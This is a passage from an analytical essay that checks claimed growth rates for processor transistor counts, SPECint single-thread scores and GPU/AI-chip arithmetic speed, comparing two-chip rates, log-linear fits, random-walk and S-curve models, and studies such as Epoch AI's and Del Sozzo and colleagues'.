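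The power figures also involve some choice. Lepak, Talbot and colleagues at AMD explain in *The Next Generation AMD Enterprise Server Product Architecture* that the owner of a 180-watt Epyc can set its power limit anywhere from 165 to 200 watts.

### One package, four dies

The Epyc 7601 has four identical dies in one package, each with an area of 213 square millimetres. WikiChip's *EPYC 7601* gives the transistor count for all four dies, 19.2 billion, while TechPowerUp's *EPYC 7601* gives the count for one, 4.8 billion. The X5690 is a single die with 1.17 billion transistors, so there are two defensible growth rates. The transistor count per product grew 56 percent a year, compared with 25 percent a year for the count per die.

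The rate based on the whole package is the right one for a customer comparing how much processors hold, because the four dies work as one processor with 32 cores. The rate based on a single die is better for measuring how quickly manufacturing improved.

Splitting the chip saved AMD money, because small dies are less likely to have defects. AMD estimates that four small dies cost 41 percent less than one large die with the same 32 cores. However, splitting the chip duplicates some circuits, since each die needs its own to communicate with the others. The four dies total 852 square millimetres, and Lepak and colleagues estimate that a single die would have needed about 777. If transistor density were the same in both designs, the single die would have had about 17.5 billion transistors, and growth since 2011 would have been 53 percent a year. The duplicated circuits therefore add only about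 2 percentage points to the rate. Most of the difference between 25 and 56 percent comes from the amount of silicon in the package.

Rupp used the transistor count for the whole package. He wrote in February 2018 that transistor counts "still follow the exponential growth line", and cited the Epyc as having the highest count that any manufacturer had disclosed for a processor. As a check, he compared it with Nvidia's GP100, a GPU with 15 billion transistors on a single die. Factories could therefore already put nearly as many transistors on one die as the Epyc has on four, at least for a GPU.

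It may seem odd that counts could stay on a trend of 41 percent a year while growing at 56 percent. The reason is where the two chips sit relative to the trend. Starting from the Intel 4004's 2,300 transistors in November 1971 and doubling every two years gives about 1.9 billion for February 2011 and 16.7 billion for June 2017. The X5690 was 37 percent below the first figure and the Epyc was 15 percent above the second, so the growth between them was faster than the trend. (Intel's own E7-8870, released two months after the X5690, had 2.6 billion transistors, and the choice of starting chip makes a large difference to the result.)

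The market research firm IC Insights found in 2020 that microprocessors had tracked Moore's curve over five decades but that growth had slowed for some other products, according to the chip industry website Design & Reuse. Transistor counts in DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, grew about 45 percent a year until the early 2000s, then about 20 percent a year for the generations up to 2016.

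The long-run rate of 41 percent also comes partly from this file, because Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) uses it. That chart shows the highest transistor count for each year, so it follows the largest chips rather than typical ones. Its last value, 58.2 billion transistors in 2021, matches the file's entry for AMD's Radeon MI250 GPU. Ending on a GPU makes almost no difference to the rate, because the file also lists Apple's M1 Max at 57 billion in the same year.

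When Rupp first extended the chart in 2015, he predicted that the number of cores would rise in proportion to the number of transistors. He noted that Intel's best server processors already had 18 cores. The file lists that processor, the Xeon E5-2699v3, with 36 threads and 5.7 billion transistors. The Epyc has 3.4 times as many transistors but only 1.8 times as many threads. By this comparison, the number of cores grew more slowly than he predicted, and the number of transistors per thread almost doubled.

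### What the SPECint scores measure

The chart labels its SPECint series "single-thread performance", but the tests behind the two scores used many threads. SPEC (2011) published a Dell test of the X5690 with the same score as the file, 46.7, on a server with two chips and 12 cores in total. SPEC (2017) published a Lenovo test of the Platinum 8180 with a score of 82.2, on a server with one chip and 28 cores. The 83.6 in the file must come from another test of the same processor. In both published tests, the compiler could automatically spread a program over all the cores. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* adjusted its data for this feature, but Rupp's file contains the scores as SPEC published them.

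The overall score is the geometric mean of 12 ratios, one for each program. Each ratio is SPEC's reference time for the program divided by the time the machine took. One program, libquantum, simulates a quantum computer, and its main loop is very easy to split among cores. Its reference time is almost six hours. The Dell server finished it in 17.7 seconds and the Lenovo server in 2.3 seconds.

The test reports give the result for each program, so it's possible to recalculate the score without libquantum.

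| | Xeon X5690 (2011) | Xeon Platinum 8180 (2017) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| libquantum | 1,170 | 8,860 | 37% |
| The other 11 programs | 34.8 | 53.7 | 7.0% |
| All 12 programs | 46.7 | 82.2 | 9.2% |

One program in twelve therefore accounts for about 30 percent of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Without it, speed grew 7 percent a year. Even that may be too high for a single thread, since the compiler could have split up parts of other programs too. Among the other eleven programs, the ratio for gobmk, which plays Go, rose only 23 percent in more than six years, while the ratio for xalancbmk, which converts XML documents, more than doubled.

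Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from thousands of results. Libquantum influenced the overall score more than any other program in the 2006 tests, and its results varied more and depended more on the number of cores. SPEC left it out of the 2017 tests, and the researchers think the likely reason is that testers could have used its large influence to raise their scores.

Removing libquantum from the tests creates a break in the chart at 2017, because only the growth before then includes gains from that program. Libquantum raised the Platinum 8180's score on the 2006 tests by about half, from 53.7 to 82.2. The factor of 9.0 builds a boost of that size into every later chip's converted score, but the boost can't grow because the new tests don't include libquantum.

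### Did the gains come from compilers?

In his 2018 post, Rupp attributed the SPECint gains mainly to compilers that parallelize and vectorize programs automatically. Vectorized programs use instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once. In 2015 he had attributed the gains instead to "clever power management" and turbo.

For the two chips in the table, turbo can't be the main explanation, because the top clock speed rose only 2 percent. But turbo did keep single programs from slowing down as the base clock rate fell.

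There is better evidence for the role of compilers. Dell used version 12 of Intel's compiler in 2011, and Lenovo used version 17. Lenovo also had the compiler use newer vector instructions, which handle twice as many whole numbers at a time. Libquantum's gains show how much automatic parallelization can do for a suitable program. Figures from Lepak and colleagues show how strongly the choice of compiler affects SPEC scores in general. They compared a server with two Epyc 7601 chips against one with two Intel Xeons on SPEC's throughput test, which runs many copies of each program at once. AMD's server was 25 percent faster with compilers optimized for each processor, and 47 percent faster with the same standard compiler on both. The Intel server's score was twice as high with Intel's own compiler (1,890) as with the standard one (943). These are AMD's own figures, some of them estimates, and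 AMD had an interest in showing that Intel's scores depended on its compiler.

The same slides also contain evidence against Rupp's explanation. AMD ran the SPEC integer programs on its new processor design and on the one it had used in 2012, with the same compiler and with both clocks fixed at 3.4 gigahertz. The new design had an estimated score of 31.5, compared with 20.7 for the old one, so it did 52 percent more work per clock step. Neither compilers nor clock rates can explain any of that gain. The two designs' server chips came out four and a half years apart, so hardware alone added more than 9 percent a year. But AMD was catching up with Intel. In the file, AMD's best processor of late 2012 scores 33.7, while an Intel processor from the same year scores 59.0. Intel had no such gap to close, so AMD's rate is probably a poor guide to Intel's progress.

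Wang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of automatic parallelization with a regression on the SPEC scores. After adjusting for the number of cores, scores were about nine times as high with the feature turned on. The compiler feature alone can't explain this difference, because the regression leaves out the test date and the feature became more common over time. By the 2017 tests, 99.93 percent of the machines used it. The regression therefore largely compares new machines with old ones, and its estimate includes the effect of everything else that improved in the meantime.

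So compilers explain a substantial part of the 9.5 percent, most clearly in libquantum. Rupp wrote that they explain most of it, but that remains uncertain. Confirming it would require testing the old and new Intel chips with the same compiler and a single thread.

The average machine seems to have improved faster than these two chips suggest. Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve to all the scores since 1995, and it rises by about 15 percent a year between February 2011 and July 2017. The curve follows the average of all the machines that companies tested, while the X5690 and the Platinum 8180 were both near the top when they came out. Because it is a smooth curve through 25 years of data, its slope in these six years partly reflects the years before and after. By either measure, single-thread performance grew at less than a third of the 50 percent rate.

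### What the file leaves out

Rupp chose the chips by hand, and the file includes no selection rule. Up to 2017 they are almost all server processors, with no laptop or phone chips. The growth rates therefore describe expensive server chips, and a different selection from the same manufacturers could give different rates for the same years.

The file also has no measure of a whole chip's performance. Its speed series is meant to show the speed of one thread, and its thread count doesn't reflect how fast each thread runs. SPEC's throughput test would provide the missing measure. According to Lepak and colleagues, a single Epyc 7601 scored 1,200 on that test and a single Intel Xeon from the generation before the Platinum 8180 scored 909. Without such scores for the earlier chips, the file can't show how quickly total output grew. Multiplying threads by SPECint scores wouldn't work either, because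 those scores already include work that several cores shared.

The file also lacks prices, such as the Epyc 7601's launch price of $4,200 (according to WikiChip), so it can't show whether buyers got more computing for their money. It has no sales figures either, so a processor that sold in the millions counts as much as one that hardly anyone bought.

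## How much does the result depend on the years, the chips chosen and the fitting method?

Between 2011 and 2017, transistor counts in Rupp's file grew by 10 to 56 percent a year, depending on which two chips one compares and whether one counts a die or a whole package. A line fitted to all 17 chips with known counts gives 42 percent. Seven years is too short to distinguish 42 percent from 50, and the longer series mostly give about 40 percent or less.

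### Changing the first and last chips

The 56 percent rate starts from Intel's Xeon X5690 of February 2011, which had 1.17 billion transistors. Two months later Intel released the Xeon E7-8870, with 2.6 billion. Starting from that chip cuts the rate to 38 percent, although the last chip, AMD's Epyc 7601, is the same:

(19.2 ÷ 2.6)^(1/6.17) − 1 = 0.38

Comparing the E7-8870 with the Epyc shows how the largest processors grew, because they have the highest counts of any 2011 and 2017 chips in the file. But Intel made the E7-8870 for big servers with up to eight processors, while the X5690 and the Epyc both went into servers with two. A company replacing its ordinary two-processor servers would therefore have seen the larger increase, from the X5690 to the Epyc.

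The table shows the yearly growth from each starting chip to five possible endpoints.

| Final chip | Transistors | Growth from X5690 | Growth from E7-8870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Power9, August 2016 | 8.0 billion | 42% | 23% |
| One die of the Epyc 7601, June 2017 | 4.8 billion | 25% | 10% |
| Whole Epyc 7601, June 2017 | 19.2 billion | 56% | 38% |
| AMD Epyc 7742, August 2019 | 39.5 billion | 51% | 39% |
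| AMD Radeon MI250, September 2021 | 58.2 billion | 45% | 35% |

Only one pair comes close to 50 percent, and it has no special claim to be the right one.

The file lists the Power9, which it seems to mislabel as a Power8, under the date it was announced. IBM didn't plan to sell the chip until 2018, according to PC Perspective's *IBM Prepares Power9 CPUs to Power Servers and Supercomputers in 2018* (2016). If we use April 2018, the date in the file's other Power9 row, growth since the E7-8870 falls from 23 to 17 percent. However, the 23 percent rate doesn't depend on the IBM chip, because Intel's Xeon E5-2699v4, listed in the file with 7.2 billion transistors and a date of April 2016, gives the same rate.

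The largest chips in the file grew fairly slowly until 2016, and then the highest count rose 2.4-fold in ten months. According to WikiChip's *ISSCC 2018* (2018), a report on a talk by AMD, the company needed an ordinary desktop processor, while its business customers wanted a sudden large increase in cores per server. AMD designed one die for both markets and put four of them in each Epyc. That packaging decision accounts for most of the jump at the end of the series.

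The rate of 10 percent for a single die has the opposite problem. AMD kept the die small enough for a desktop processor, so its transistor count is a poor measure of the most that a factory could fit on one die. Apple's M1 Max of August 2021, which has 57 billion transistors on a single die, is a better endpoint. Growth from the E7-8870 to the M1 Max was 35 percent a year, the same as for the MI250.

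These choices matter less over longer periods. Switching the starting chip changes the rate by 17 percentage points if the series ends in June 2017, but by 10 points if it ends in 2021. Whether we count the whole package or a single die also matters less over a longer period. From the Intel 4004 of 1971 to the Epyc, growth was 42 percent a year for the whole package and 38 percent for one die.

### Fitting a line through all the chips

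Comparing two chips ignores all the others. A log-linear fit uses every chip, by finding the straight line that passes closest to the logarithms of their transistor counts:

ln(*N*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + error

Here *N* is a chip's transistor count, *t* is the number of years since the start of the series, *a* is the height of the line at the start, and *b* is its slope. The error is the vertical distance between the chip and the line. Least squares chooses *a* and *b* to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, which gives

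*b* = Σ(*t* − mean *t*)(ln *N* − mean ln *N*) ÷ Σ(*t* − mean *t*)²

and an annual growth rate of e^*b* − 1.

The file has transistor counts for 17 chips from February 2011 to June 2017. With *t* as the number of months since February 2011 divided by 12, and the counts in billions, the fitted line is

ln(*N*) = 0.287 + 0.352 × *t*

The line starts at 1.33 billion transistors, rises 42 percent a year and reaches 12.4 billion in June 2017. The Epyc has 55 percent more transistors than that. Misreading the date 2017.06 as a decimal year, rather than as June 2017, gives a growth rate of 44 percent.

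The uncertainty in the slope depends on how widely the chips scatter around the line and how far apart their dates are:

standard error of *b* = *s* ÷ √Σ(*t* − mean *t*)²

Here *s*, the typical size of the errors, is 0.375, so a typical chip has about 45 percent more or about 31 percent fewer transistors than the line predicts. The square root is 7.36, so the standard error is 0.051. With 17 chips, the 95 percent interval extends 2.13 standard errors on each side of the slope, from 0.243 to 0.461, or 28 to 59 percent growth a year. If the assumptions behind the method hold, 95 percent of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. This one contains both 41 and 50 percent.

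Changing the sample gives the following results.

| Chips in the fit | Number of chips | Growth per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with known counts, 2011 to 2017 | 17 | 42% | 28% to 59% |
| The same without the Epyc | 16 | 36% | 21% to 54% |
| The same, counting one die per package | 17 | 32% | 17% to 49% |
| Largest chip of each year, 2011 to 2017 | 6 | 35% | 17% to 56% |
| All with known counts, 2011 to 2021 | 26 | 39% | 32% to 46% |

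The fitted rates vary from 32 to 42 percent, a much narrower range than in the two-chip comparisons. Leaving the X5690 out of the fit lowers the rate only from 42 to 41 percent. The Epyc has more influence because it is at the end of the series and 55 percent above the line, while the X5690 is only 12 percent below it.

The third row counts one die for the Epyc and one for AMD's Opteron 6284SE of 2012, whose count in the file probably covers two. One could equally make the file consistent by doubling the count for the Opteron 6380, so that every count covers a whole package. That gives a growth rate of 41 percent.

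Of the five fits, only the fit to 2021 has an interval that excludes 50 percent by a clear margin. It also covers a less uniform set of chips, because the later rows include two GPUs and two Apple chips for personal computers.

### Why the interval may be too narrow

The interval of 28 to 59 percent assumes that the 17 errors are independent, which is probably false. Three of the chips are Xeons of the same generation, which Intel made in the same factories and released in September 2014, but they count as three separate pieces of evidence.

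A more serious problem is that a setback may be permanent. Suppose a manufacturer's next generation of chips comes a year late. A log-linear fit assumes that later chips will return to the old trend line. But growth could just as plausibly continue at the old rate from the lower level, so that every later chip is also a year behind.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe this as a random walk with drift. In their model, the logarithm changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

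ln(*N* this year) = ln(*N* last year) + drift + shock

The shocks add up over time instead of disappearing. The best estimate of the drift is the average of the yearly changes. In that average all the intermediate values cancel out, since each one is added once and subtracted once, leaving

estimated drift = (ln *N* in the last year − ln *N* in the first year) ÷ number of years

Only the first and last values matter, which is how the two-chip comparisons work. The standard error is

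standard error of the drift = volatility ÷ √(number of years)

where volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Measuring more chips within the same years doesn't reduce this error. Only a longer period does.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They made each forecast from six years of past costs and compared it with the costs that followed. In 6,391 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, the errors grew with time much as the model predicts. They also report that its forecasts are better on average than those from a fitted trend line, especially over short periods. Cost records for a single technology are rarely long enough to show which model is right for it.

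Over 38 years of data, the cost per transistor had a volatility of 0.24. The volatility of transistor counts may differ, but this figure gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in a growth estimate. If counts rose by an average of 50 percent a year for seven years with the same volatility, the estimated drift would be ln 1.5, or 0.405, with a standard error of 0.24 ÷ √7, or 0.091. The 95 percent interval would be 0.405 ± 1.96 × 0.091, which is growth of 26 to 79 percent a year. The series would have to cover about 64 years, longer than microprocessors have existed, for the interval around 50 percent to exclude 41 percent.

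Even this interval may be too narrow, because the shocks aren't independent. Farmer and Lafond found that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another good one. Ignoring this made the predicted squared errors too small by about a factor of two. They describe the link between neighbouring years with a number that is zero if there is no link, and 0.63 fits their forecasts best. That value widens the seven-year interval to between 18 and 90 percent. For transistors alone they estimate 0.19, which gives 22 to 84 percent, though they consider estimates for a single technology unreliable.

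The volatility in Rupp's file is higher still, at about 0.47 when calculated from the largest chip of each year from 2011 to 2017 and adjusted for the uneven gaps between them. The resulting 95 percent interval for growth is −18 to 134 percent a year, which is too wide to be useful. However, the volatility estimate rests on only five changes, and much of the volatility isn't real. For example, the highest count in the file falls from 2.6 billion in 2011 to 2.4 billion in 2012 because of which chips Rupp listed, although manufacturers could still make the larger one.

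Errors of that kind affect only one chip, as the log-linear fit assumes, but manufacturing delays may well affect later chips too, as in a random walk. Both probably affect transistor counts, so the range of 28 to 59 percent is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. Neither method accounts for the possibility that someone else would have chosen different chips.

### All chips or only the largest

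In the file, transistor counts grew 35 percent a year for the largest chips of each year and 42 percent for all the chips. The rate for all the chips is higher because small chips dropped out of the sample. The rows for 2011 and 2012 include three processors listed with 1.2 billion transistors or fewer, less than half the highest count of 2011. For 2016 and 2017, the file has counts for only three chips, all of them very large, because Intel had stopped publishing the figures.

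A sample of every chip is large, but its average depends on how many cheap models companies release. A frontier sample, which contains only the best chip of each year, avoids this problem and shows what manufacturers can make. But it provides only one value a year, so a single unusual product can shift the result. The two samples can give different results for GPUs, and Del Sozzo and colleagues report them separately.

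*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) has the most complete sample of processors. Sun and colleagues tried to collect every CPU and GPU that Intel, AMD and Nvidia had released since January 2000, and found 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs. The transistor counts of both rise along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, and they conclude that Moore's law was still valid. They also note that companies tend to use new manufacturing technology in expensive products first, while cheaper ones may stay on the old technology. The average chip in such a sample is therefore less advanced than the best chips available.

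Their conclusion is weaker than it sounds. They define Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, or 59 percent a year, but they don't report a growth rate for transistor counts, so the chart supports exponential growth without supporting that particular speed. For CPUs, the evidence after 2014 has the same weaknesses as Rupp's file. Intel's counts are missing for several years, and the trend appears to continue largely because AMD had started making big processors again. Sun and colleagues count a package with several dies as one chip, on the grounds that programmers can use it as if it were one. (For graphics boards that carry two separate GPUs, such as Nvidia's K80, they count only one of them.)

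The GPU data are better, since both AMD and Nvidia publish transistor counts and die sizes. Sun and colleagues compared only chips made by TSMC, because manufacturers measure transistor size in different ways. AMD and Nvidia chips made with the same generation of technology had similar numbers of transistors per square millimetre. Transistor counts grew partly because transistors shrank and partly because the largest GPU dies got bigger. Sun and colleagues conclude that shrinking transistors alone could not have kept up with Moore's law.

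### Growth that comes in phases

All the fits so far assume one growth rate for the whole period. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, instead fitted a trend with a break, a date at which the growth rate can change. Their frontier sample consists of the chip with the most transistors per square millimetre in each year from 1959 to 2013, chosen from those made by Intel and Fairchild (where Moore worked before he co-founded Intel). They left out lesser chips because the early records cover only top models, and because products based on older technology would hide what was possible at the time.

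With one break in the trend, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in the early phase and every 25 months afterwards, or 81 and then 39 percent a year. Those rates are close to Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975. Chip area also grew, doubling every 8.3 years, or about 9 percent a year, so transistor density grew more slowly than the count. Density doubled every 17 months from 1959 and every 33 months from 1973, or 63 and then 29 percent a year. In the later phase, 29 percent growth in density and 9 percent growth in area combine to about 40 percent, close to the 39 percent growth in the count.

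A single rate of 29 percent since 1973 doesn't describe the density data very well. Every value from 1999 onwards is above the fitted line, and the errors in neighbouring years are strongly related. Burg and Ausubel therefore tried S-shaped curves, in which growth starts fast and then levels off. They compared the fits using the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as a curve gets closer to the data and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The two straight lines scored −26, two S-curves scored −40, and six S-curves scored −46.

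In the version with six curves, density rises at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changes for at least three. A tenfold rise is 47 percent a year over six years, but 29 percent a year over the full nine. If this pattern is real, the growth rate measured over a short period depends heavily on which years it covers. A seven-year series would show growth of about 39 percent a year if it included a whole six-year rise, and about 25 percent if it included all three flat years. A rate of nearly 50 percent could therefore be correct for the years it covers and still be far above the long-run rate.

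The six waves may come from the fitting method or from chance. Six S-curves with three parameters each use 18 parameters to describe at most 55 yearly values. The starting values were also chosen by searching the data for bursts of growth followed by flat periods, which makes the procedure more likely to find them. A random walk can produce similar patterns by chance, because a run of good or bad shocks moves the series away from its trend for years. Burg and Ausubel compared the S-curves only with the two straight lines, so we can't tell from their scores whether the waves fit better than a random walk would.

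The type of curve also affects the forecast, because a straight line on a logarithmic chart rises forever, while an S-curve eventually levels off. The later of the two S-curves levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, but the Epyc's dies had already reached about 22.5 million in 2017. Burg and Ausubel did expect another wave of growth, and perhaps a second after it, before density stops rising. They based this projection on another S-curve, fitted to the midpoints of the six waves, and they call it speculative.

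## How fast have graphics and AI chips improved?

The speed of graphics and AI chips has grown much faster than that of ordinary processors in recent years, but two current estimates of the rate differ widely. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia's datacenter GPUs became 62 percent faster each year in 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), while Epoch AI estimates 36 percent a year for AI chips. Over ten years, the higher rate multiplies speed by about 127 and the lower rate by about 22. Most of the gap comes from how the two studies treat tensor cores, Nvidia's units for multiplying grids of numbers.

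### The two estimates

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 datacenter GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025, and fitted a log-linear trend to each measure. They also fitted trends to a frontier sample of 18 chips, about one per year. They chose these by averaging each chip's peak speed in three number formats and taking the fastest chip that had a published price.

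Epoch AI's rate for FP16 comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), which reports a similar trend for 32-bit arithmetic. The memory figures in the last column come from Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 chips, *Trends in machine learning hardware*.

| Growth per year | All 102 Nvidia GPUs | Best Nvidia GPU of each year | Epoch AI |
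|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 68.7% | 36% |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 57.8% | 28% |
| FP64 speed, chips with many FP64 units | 40.1% | 41.2% | not given |
| FP64 speed, chips with few FP64 units | 20.1% | not given | not given |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 29.8% | 19% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 29.6% | 18% |

The FP32 rate of 51.4 percent is the closest to 50, but it depends on counting a 19-bit format as 32-bit. Without that format, growth was about 35 percent.

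FP64, the most precise of these formats, matters mainly for scientific computing, and its growth has reversed. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, had a peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP64, the highest in the data. By 2025 Nvidia had cut FP64 back so far that AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in that format. Nvidia says its Rubin GPU, now entering full production, reaches 33 trillion, about half the H100's peak four years earlier. AI doesn't need such precision, and Nvidia's customers get more value from chip space used for 16-bit or smaller units.

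### One series or two

A modern Nvidia chip has two peak speeds in FP16, one for its ordinary cores and one for its tensor cores. On the H100, the tensor cores are more than seven times as fast.

Del Sozzo and colleagues use the ordinary cores' speed for chips released before 2017 and the tensor cores' speed after that. They argue that the two kinds of core compete for the same space, so a chip designer can trade one for the other. A buyer who wants to train an AI model will also use whichever is faster.

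Epoch AI's 2023 study separates chips' speeds by the number of bits, the layout of those bits and the type of unit that does the arithmetic, because a gain from switching units or formats is different from a gain within one of them. Another reason was that only eight chips in the study had a tensor-core figure for FP16, which Epoch AI considered too few to estimate a growth rate. It did estimate that a chip's tensor cores in FP16 were, on average, about eight times as fast as its ordinary cores in FP32. At the normal rate of doubling every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain would take about seven years.

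The effect on the growth rate is easy to see with Nvidia's leading chips, using the speeds in Epoch AI's data.

| Units counted | First chip | Last chip | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cores throughout | P100, 2016: 21 trillion FLOP/s | H100, 2022: 130 trillion | 33% |
| Tensor cores throughout | V100, 2017: 120 trillion | B300, 2025: 2,500 trillion | 45% |
| Ordinary cores, then tensor cores | P100, 2016: 21 trillion | B300, 2025: 2,500 trillion | 66% |

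The rate reaches 60 percent a year only if the period includes the switch from one kind of core to the other, and neither kind improved that fast by itself. Part of the 45 percent rate comes from packaging, because the B300 has two dies and the V100 has one. Tensor-core speed per die grew 33 percent a year.

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in FP16 in 2017, but by 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. If Nvidia's best chip improved by about 44 percent a year over those eight years, AMD's must have improved by nearly 80 percent a year. AMD's growth includes the addition of its own version of tensor cores in 2020, while Nvidia's best chip already had tensor cores in 2017.

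Epoch AI's separation isn't complete, however. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 84 speeds in its FP16 series rises 36 percent a year, the same as the published rate. But eight of those chips, including Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI300X, have the same speed in the FP16 series as in Epoch AI's tensor-core series. Most of them are recent and very fast, so they make the line steeper. Without them the rate falls to 27 percent. Some of the eight, such as Amazon's Trainium, are specialised AI chips that may not have a separate ordinary speed to list. Epoch AI's data now also include 59 tensor-core speeds for 16-bit formats, and a line fitted to those in the same way rises 33 percent a year.

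A strict separation would therefore widen the gap between the two studies. Across many manufacturers, 16-bit speed grew by about 27 percent a year on ordinary units and 33 percent on tensor cores.

### TF32 and the years before 2016

Sources also differ on what counts as 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's tensor cores can't multiply ordinary FP32 numbers, but since 2020 they have supported TF32, a 19-bit format that replaces FP32 in AI work. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32 as FP32 because they want to measure peak 32-bit performance, whether it comes from tensor cores or ordinary ones. Epoch AI treats TF32 as a separate format.

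The choice between ordinary FP32 and TF32 matters most in 2020. On ordinary cores, that year's A100 was only about 20 percent faster in FP32 than the 2019 V100S, but its TF32 speed was ten times the V100S's FP32 speed. Over the 18 years from the Tesla C870 (2007) to the B300, ordinary FP32 speed rose about 230-fold, from 0.35 trillion to 80 trillion FLOP/s, or 35 percent a year. With TF32 as the endpoint, the increase is about 3,200-fold, or 57 percent a year.

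FP16 poses a different problem because Nvidia's GPUs had no hardware for it before 2016. Earlier chips could run 16-bit programs but did the arithmetic on their 32-bit units. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore use a chip's FP32 speed as its FP16 speed for those years, which is reasonable because a user at the time would have got no more than that. Epoch AI instead starts its FP16 series in 2016.

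The substitution adds a jump to the series because the P100 was twice as fast in FP16 as in FP32. One extra doubling over 18 years adds about 4 percentage points to the yearly rate if the chip is otherwise unchanged. The early years lower the average only slightly, though. FP32 speed grew by about 45 percent a year between the C870 and the M40 of 2015, without new formats or tensor cores.

The highest FP16 speed in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data is 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, about 6,400 times the C870's speed. Ordinary 32-bit cores became 230 times as fast, and the move from those cores to 16-bit tensor cores increased speed by a further factor of 28. These gains equal 35 percent and 20 percent a year, which combine to 63 percent. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the growth came from the move to tensor cores.

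### Which chips belong in the sample

Epoch AI includes a chip if developers used it to train a notable AI model, if large cloud companies rent it out for AI work, or if the manufacturer clearly designed it for AI. Its FP16 series therefore includes gaming cards, low-power chips and products from about a dozen companies, several of them Chinese. Each variant counts as a separate entry, and the V100 alone accounts for ten of the 84.

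Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives a lot of weight to chips that hardly anyone uses. Nvidia sells more than 90 percent of datacenter GPUs, so they consider its products a better guide to what most AI companies can buy. Measured growth also tends to be slower when weaker chips enter a mixed sample late. For example, Intel's Max 1100 of 2023 is listed at 22 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, about the same as Nvidia's P100 from seven years earlier.

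The argument for the wider sample is that it describes the industry rather than one company's successes. Google trains its models on its own chips, and AMD's chips are now competitive in their published specifications. A sample limited to the most successful company will probably show faster progress than the industry as a whole.

Still, the choice of chips seems to affect the growth rate less than the choice of cores. On ordinary cores, Nvidia's leading chips improved by 33 percent a year, against 27 percent for Epoch AI's wider sample without the eight doubtful entries. On tensor cores, the rates are 45 and 33 percent. The choice of chips accounts for roughly 6 to 12 percentage points, while combining the two kinds of core adds more than 20. This split is only approximate because it compares rates from single pairs of chips with rates from fitted lines.

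The lowest rate, 23 percent a year, comes from measuring a wide sample of GPUs without their tensor cores. Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto, whose work Del Sozzo and colleagues cite, included Nvidia and AMD GPUs of every class, from laptops to datacenters.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, several of whom work at Epoch AI, found that 16-bit speed per chip in the largest AI systems grew 60 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 50 to 70 percent. The estimate is based on 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. For AI chips in general, the researchers quote Epoch AI's annual growth rates of 38 percent for 16-bit speed (28 to 48) and 28 percent for 32-bit speed (24 to 32). They think chip speed grew faster in supercomputers because these use the best chips available rather than average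 ones.

That is probably only part of the explanation, since the supercomputer figures include tensor cores, while the FP16 rate used for comparison mostly doesn't. The 60 percent rate is also higher than the leading systems alone would suggest. Summit, the largest system in 2019, used V100s, and Colossus, the largest in March 2025, used H100s and the closely related H200s. Tensor-core speed rose about eightfold between the V100 and the H100, or 41 percent a year over those six years. Some of the other early systems must have had slower chips, or the timing of the purchases must have made the fitted line steeper.

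The 62 percent rate fairly describes the growth in 16-bit arithmetic that an Nvidia customer could get from one product between 2007 and 2025. It is too high as a guide to the coming years because it includes a one-time gain from the introduction of tensor cores. The growth rate of tensor-core speed since 2017, 33 to 45 percent, is a better starting point.

Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, suggests a rate at or below the bottom of that range. Its FP16 peak is 4,000 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 2,200 trillion for the B200 of March 2024. That is growth of roughly 25 to 35 percent a year, depending on which month of 2026 is counted as Rubin's release.

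### Huang's law

Nvidia's own estimate of its progress is much higher. Huang's law, which *IEEE Spectrum* named after Nvidia's chief executive, holds that GPU speed on AI work roughly doubles every year. It is based on each generation's peak speed in the smallest number format it supports, so the format changes over time.

In the version Huang presented in 2024, speed rose about 1,000-fold in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this is 138 percent a year, and trace it to two figures, 19 trillion FLOP/s for the P100 in 2016 and 20,000 trillion for the B200 in 2024. The P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200's is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that half the numbers in the calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. With 16-bit numbers and no skipping, the B200 is about 116 times as fast as the P100, which is growth of 81 percent a year, or 66 percent a year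 per die.

In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained a 1,000-fold gain in chip performance over ten years (summarised in Merritt, *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia blog). In 2026 he told an audience at the National University of Singapore that the gain had reached 5,000-fold over 12 years (Dally, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026).

| Source of the gain | Ten years (2023 talk) | Per year | Twelve years (2026 talk) | Per year |
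|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 times | 32% | 32 times | 33% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 29% | about 13 times | 24% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 times | 7% | 2 times | 6% |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 times | 9.6% | 3 times | 9.6% |
| Two dies instead of one | none | none | 2 times | 6% |
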